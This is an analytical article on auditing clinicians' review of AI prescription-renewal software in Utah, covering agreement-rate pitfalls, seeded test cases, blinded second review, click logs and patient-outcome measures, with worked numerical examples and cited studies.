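Three quantities determine how often clinicians disagree with the software:

- *e*, the share of its recommendations that are wrong
- *d*, the share of those wrong recommendations that the clinician catches
- *f*, the share of right recommendations that the clinician rejects

A clinician disagrees by rejecting either a wrong recommendation or a right one, so:

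disagreement = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

An auditor who knows only the agreement rate has one equation with three unknowns. The table applies that equation to two hypothetical services, each with 1,000 recommendations to renew. The inputs are made up, chosen so that both services match the 91 per cent agreement rate from Utah's first five months.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (*e*) | 2% | 10% |
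| Wrong ones caught (*d*) | 90% | 30% |
| Right ones rejected (*f*) | 7.35% | 6.67% |
| Wrong and rejected | 18 | 30 |
| Right but rejected | 72 | 60 |
| Total disagreements | 90 | 90 |
| **Wrong but approved** | **2** | **70** |

Service B sends out 35 times as many bad renewals as Service A, but its clinicians also catch more errors, 30 against 18. A company that advertised that count would make the worse service look better. A clinician who refused every eleventh case without opening any cases would also report a 91 per cent approval rate, regardless of the software's quality.

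The problem gets worse when the agreement rate is a pass mark, because software can then pass when its reviewers miss its errors. Legion Health's physicians must agree with its software more than 98 per cent of the time before the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reduces their review. Software that was wrong 10 per cent of the time would pass if reviewers caught a tenth of its errors and rejected one good recommendation in 200. Software that was wrong only 2 per cent of the time would fail if reviewers caught nine-tenths of its errors and rejected one good recommendation in 100.

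The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It asked for evaluations that also look for missed problems and wrongly approved refills. Doctronic's risk ratings of disputed cases can't provide this, because they leave out any bad renewal that both the software and the physician accepted.

An audit that looks only at how often reviewers agree with software can miss a large change in how many problems they find. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital pharmacy in southern China where software checked prescriptions for intravenous drugs and pharmacists rechecked the ones it had approved. In 2018 the pharmacists found fault with 94 of 39,798 prescriptions, or 0.24 per cent. The hospital then made doctors submit most prescriptions a day ahead, which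 gave the pharmacists more time, and staff began updating the software regularly. Over the 12 months from June 2019, the same pharmacists found fault with 400 of 39,810, or 1 per cent. The number of problems found had more than quadrupled, while agreement with the software had fallen only from 99.8 to 99.0 per cent.

If bad prescriptions were equally common in both periods, the pharmacists missed at least three-quarters of them in the earlier one. The study can't confirm that, because several things changed at once and the doctors' prescribing may have changed too. But it lists too little time and overdependence on the software among the main reasons for the earlier misses.

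### What a clean record can prove

If physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This estimate uses the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* cases contain no serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 1,250 clean cases, the total for the first two phases of Utah's original plan, the rate could still be as high as 0.24 per cent, or 240 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals.

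Both limits hold only if the reviewer recognises every error. Reviewers as weak as Service B's, who catch 30 per cent of errors, could find none in 250 cases even if the true error rate were 4 per cent, or in 1,250 cases if it were 0.8 per cent. The limits also apply only to later cases that resemble the ones already checked.

Even if Doctronic had heard about every adverse event, finding none in fewer than 600 renewals could not rule out a rate of 0.5 per cent.

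Sampling makes rare dangers even harder to find. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a month with 2,000 renewals will contain two dangerous ones on average. A 5 per cent sample covers 100 renewals and has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of the two. After a year of such samples the chance reaches about 70 per cent, but by then about 24 patients will have received a dangerous renewal. These odds again assume that the reviewer recognises every dangerous renewal in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent of them, the chance of finding one in a given month drops to about 3 per cent.

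A service can make its audit more likely to include a dangerous renewal without reviewing more cases. If half of the dangerous renewals come from the 200 patients with kidney disease or long drug lists, using all 100 reviews on those patients raises the monthly chance of including at least one to about 40 per cent. The service would then learn nothing about the other 1,800 patients, so some of the sample should stay random.

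### Seeded test cases

The most direct way to measure *d* is to put cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the clinician catches. For instance, the service could take an old renewal like Glenn's, in which the patient mentions a new 10 mg dose but the draft still lists 20 mg. It could then change the identifying details and give the case to 30 clinicians on different days. The system must stop any approved test case before it reaches a pharmacy.

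The queue also needs test cases that are known to be safe, which measure *f*. With both numbers, an auditor can rearrange the formula to estimate how often the software is wrong:

*e* = (disagreement − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For the imaginary services, this gives the correct error rates of 2 and 10 per cent. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the auditor put Service A's *f* at 6.35 per cent instead of 7.35, the estimated error rate would rise from 2 to 3.2 per cent.

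Airports have used seeded tests on a large scale. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices them. This gives officers frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. Officers at the airport in this study caught 88 per cent of the images.

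But some of the images could be recognised as fake. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of them and judged that 34 per cent were badly placed or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. For images projected onto loose items in a tray, the share was 65 per cent. Officers can learn to spot fake images rather than bombs, in which case the 88 per cent may overstate how many real threats the airport would catch. However, the officers had just spent an hour learning what to look for, and they said only 14 per cent of the images looked artificial in general.

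Telehealth clinicians would pick up similar clues if every test patient had an odd name or an obvious overdose. They should not know which cases are tests, because people behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Researchers send pretend customers to pharmacies for the same reason, as in *Evaluation of Community Pharmacists’ Competences in Identifying and Resolve Drug-Related Problems*, a study in Khartoum. Someone outside the company should write the cases, since the company could inflate its results by planting easy errors.

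The test cases should cover several kinds of error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids to hospital patients, staff identified or avoided a median of six of the eight planted problems, but results varied widely by problem. Nearly everyone drew up the right volume, while only 55 per cent noticed a documented allergy, and the same share noticed that the drug was wrong. Clinicians at a renewal service might likewise catch wrong doses but miss the ibuprofen.

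Outsiders can run a version of this test by posing as patients, as Jain and colleagues did with online contraception services. In 45 visits, the invented patient was a woman for whom certain pills were unsuitable, and the services prescribed an unsuitable pill in three of them. Because there were so few visits, the confidence interval for guideline adherence was wide, from 86 to 100 per cent. Two of the three mistakes involved the same invented patient, who had a rare liver tumour, which suggests that some forms or prescribers overlooked that condition in particular. Test patients check the service as a whole, so they can't show whether the form or the clinician prevented a mistake in the other 42 visits.

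The test patient must also be someone the service should refuse. AJMC (2026), a managed-care news outlet, reports a study in JAMA in which a pretend patient asked 49 websites for weight-loss injections, and 45 prescribed them. The patient met the clinical criteria for the drug, so those approvals were not in themselves mistakes. The study is good evidence of thin screening, but it can't show how many of the sites would have refused an unsuitable patient.

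### A blinded second review

In a blinded second review, another clinician judges a sample of the first clinician's cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first clinician's decision. The sample has to include approved cases because they contain the errors the first clinician missed.

In Utah, second physicians saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so they could not catch any that the first had wrongly approved. Slides from the State of Utah mention an independent evaluation and "third-party validation of reported data". Validating the data could confirm that physicians agreed with the software 91 per cent of the time, but not that they were right to agree.

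The state's comparison of its reviewers with one another has a similar weakness. Two clinicians who approve everything will always agree, and two who each refuse 9 per cent of cases at random will still agree about 84 per cent of the time.

A proper second review can expose a bad service with a small sample. Among 100 approved renewals, a reviewer who missed nothing would find, on average, about eight wrong approvals at Service B and fewer than one at Service A. Reviewing 100 renewals at five minutes each would take little more than a day. Distinguishing between two good services would take thousands of cases.

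An audit has to grade second reviewers' objections by seriousness, because reviewers can be as strict as they like. *The impact of a prescription review and prescriber feedback system* reports a trial in primary care clinics in which pharmacists found errors in 48 per cent of the prescriptions they reviewed in the first month (2,055 of 4,280). That rate probably includes many errors that would never have hurt anyone. The pharmacists also reached only about 60 per cent of prescribers each month, partly because they collected prescriptions during a five-day window. Clinicians who know when the window falls could take more care only on those days.

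The second reviewer may also lack the same information as the first. If neither can see Glenn's kidney results, both may approve the prescription, and the audit will record a success. Giving the second reviewer the full health record would fix that, but auditors should then count separately the errors that the first clinician could have seen and those that were hidden because the screen didn't show the necessary information.

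### Time and click logs

A log can record when the clinician opened a case, which parts they displayed and when they approved it. It is the strongest evidence of what the clinician did not do. For example, if only the transcript mentioned the 10 mg dose and the clinician never opened the transcript, they did not check the dose against the patient's account. A log can also show 20 approvals in the same second, or a clinician who spends 15 seconds on every case, whether the patient takes one drug or nine.

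Logs are much weaker evidence that someone did check. The Australian students often opened the right reference page and still prescribed the dangerous drug. Clinicians who know the rule can scroll to the bottom without reading, and software could do the scrolling for them. No published study seems to have tested whether logs can be used to identify careless reviewers in telehealth.

Doctronic has promised to log its software's decisions, but a comparable record of the physician's review would have to come from somewhere else.

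Outsiders can measure only the total time a site takes to issue a prescription. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, reports that some of the weight-loss sites in the JAMA study did so in under five minutes. The clinician can't have spent longer than that on the review, and may have spent far less.

Chen and colleagues used records for a different purpose, to find where errors arose. They filmed the pharmacy's entire workflow, and two senior pharmacists independently reviewed the video and paperwork. Many of the causes they found were faults in the process that a reviewer looking only for someone to blame could have missed, including small print on labels, similar-looking drugs on the same shelf and too little time.

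### How often each clinician changes or refuses

Comparing clinicians takes little work, since the service already has the data. If the service assigns cases at random and most clinicians refuse about 9 per cent, a clinician who has refused none of 400 is almost certainly working differently.

Whether a low rejection rate is suspicious depends on how often the software is wrong. If it makes an average of one error in 500 recommendations, a clinician who rejects every wrong recommendation and no others still has about a 45 per cent chance of rejecting none of 400. If patients aren't assigned at random, a low rate may only mean that the clinician gets the easy ones.

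These rates are also the easiest measures to game. A clinician who hears that refusing too few requests looks bad can refuse a few at random, or occasionally cut 90 tablets to 30. Managers can also use the same table to question clinicians who refuse often, as Cerebral did with clinicians it thought prescribed too little.

The rates are more informative when clinicians can overrule both the software's proposed renewals and its escalations. Utah's physicians objected to some of each. A physician who approved every prescription would have objected to all of the escalations, and one who followed the software would have objected to nothing. The mixture is therefore a modest sign that the physicians were using their own judgement, but it doesn't show that their judgement was good.

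### What happens to the patients

Only patient outcomes can reveal harm that the software, the clinician and the auditor all missed, but they are slow to appear and noisy. If one in 50 of Service B's bad renewals put someone in hospital within three months, that would mean 1.4 extra admissions per 1,000 patients. If 40 of the 1,000 would have gone to hospital anyway, a study would need more than 300,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

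More sensitive outcomes help an audit tell careful review from automatic approval. For lisinopril, a service could order a potassium test for a random sample of patients a month after renewal and count the dangerous results. It would have to follow up with patients who missed the test, because they may differ from those who took it.

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to report any adverse outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Under that rule, a company can keep its record clean by not asking about outcomes. Linking renewals to hospital and insurance records would make reporting depend less on which patients complain. The office has left most outcome measures for later phases, which is understandable with so few patients, but those phases also have less physician review.

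### Judging clinicians fairly

A quick approval is a reason to look at a case, but it does not prove neglect. The clinician may have renewed the same drug for the same patient three months earlier, or the clock may have started only after the clinician had read the answers in a preview.

Flagging reviewers who fall below a time limit can catch more careful clinicians than careless ones. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers, 10 of them careless, and 90 per cent of the careless reviewers and 20 per cent of the careful ones average under 30 seconds per review. A 30-second limit would flag nine careless clinicians and 18 careful ones. These numbers are invented, but time may separate real reviewers even less well, because the students who missed the dangerous drug had spent only slightly less of their time checking than those who caught it.

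Auditors should be similarly cautious in interpreting seeded tests. A clinician who catches 90 per cent of errors will miss at least one in a set of 20 test cases about 88 per cent of the time. In a team of 30 equally good clinicians, the chance that at least one will catch 15 or fewer of the 20 errors through bad luck is roughly 73 per cent. A low score should lead to more test cases and perhaps retraining, as it does at airports, before anyone considers discipline.

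The service should also record with each score how many cases were waiting, what the screen displayed, and whether the missing result was available. The pharmacists in Chen's study found four times as many problems after the hospital changed how they worked. An auditor who had ranked them in 2018 might have blamed individual pharmacists for misses that the timetable caused.

Clinicians need access to these records too. If the line about the 10 mg dose had never loaded, a saved copy of the screen could protect Glenn's clinician by showing what was displayed. Such a copy was missing in the case of Samnani, the UK Meds pharmacist.
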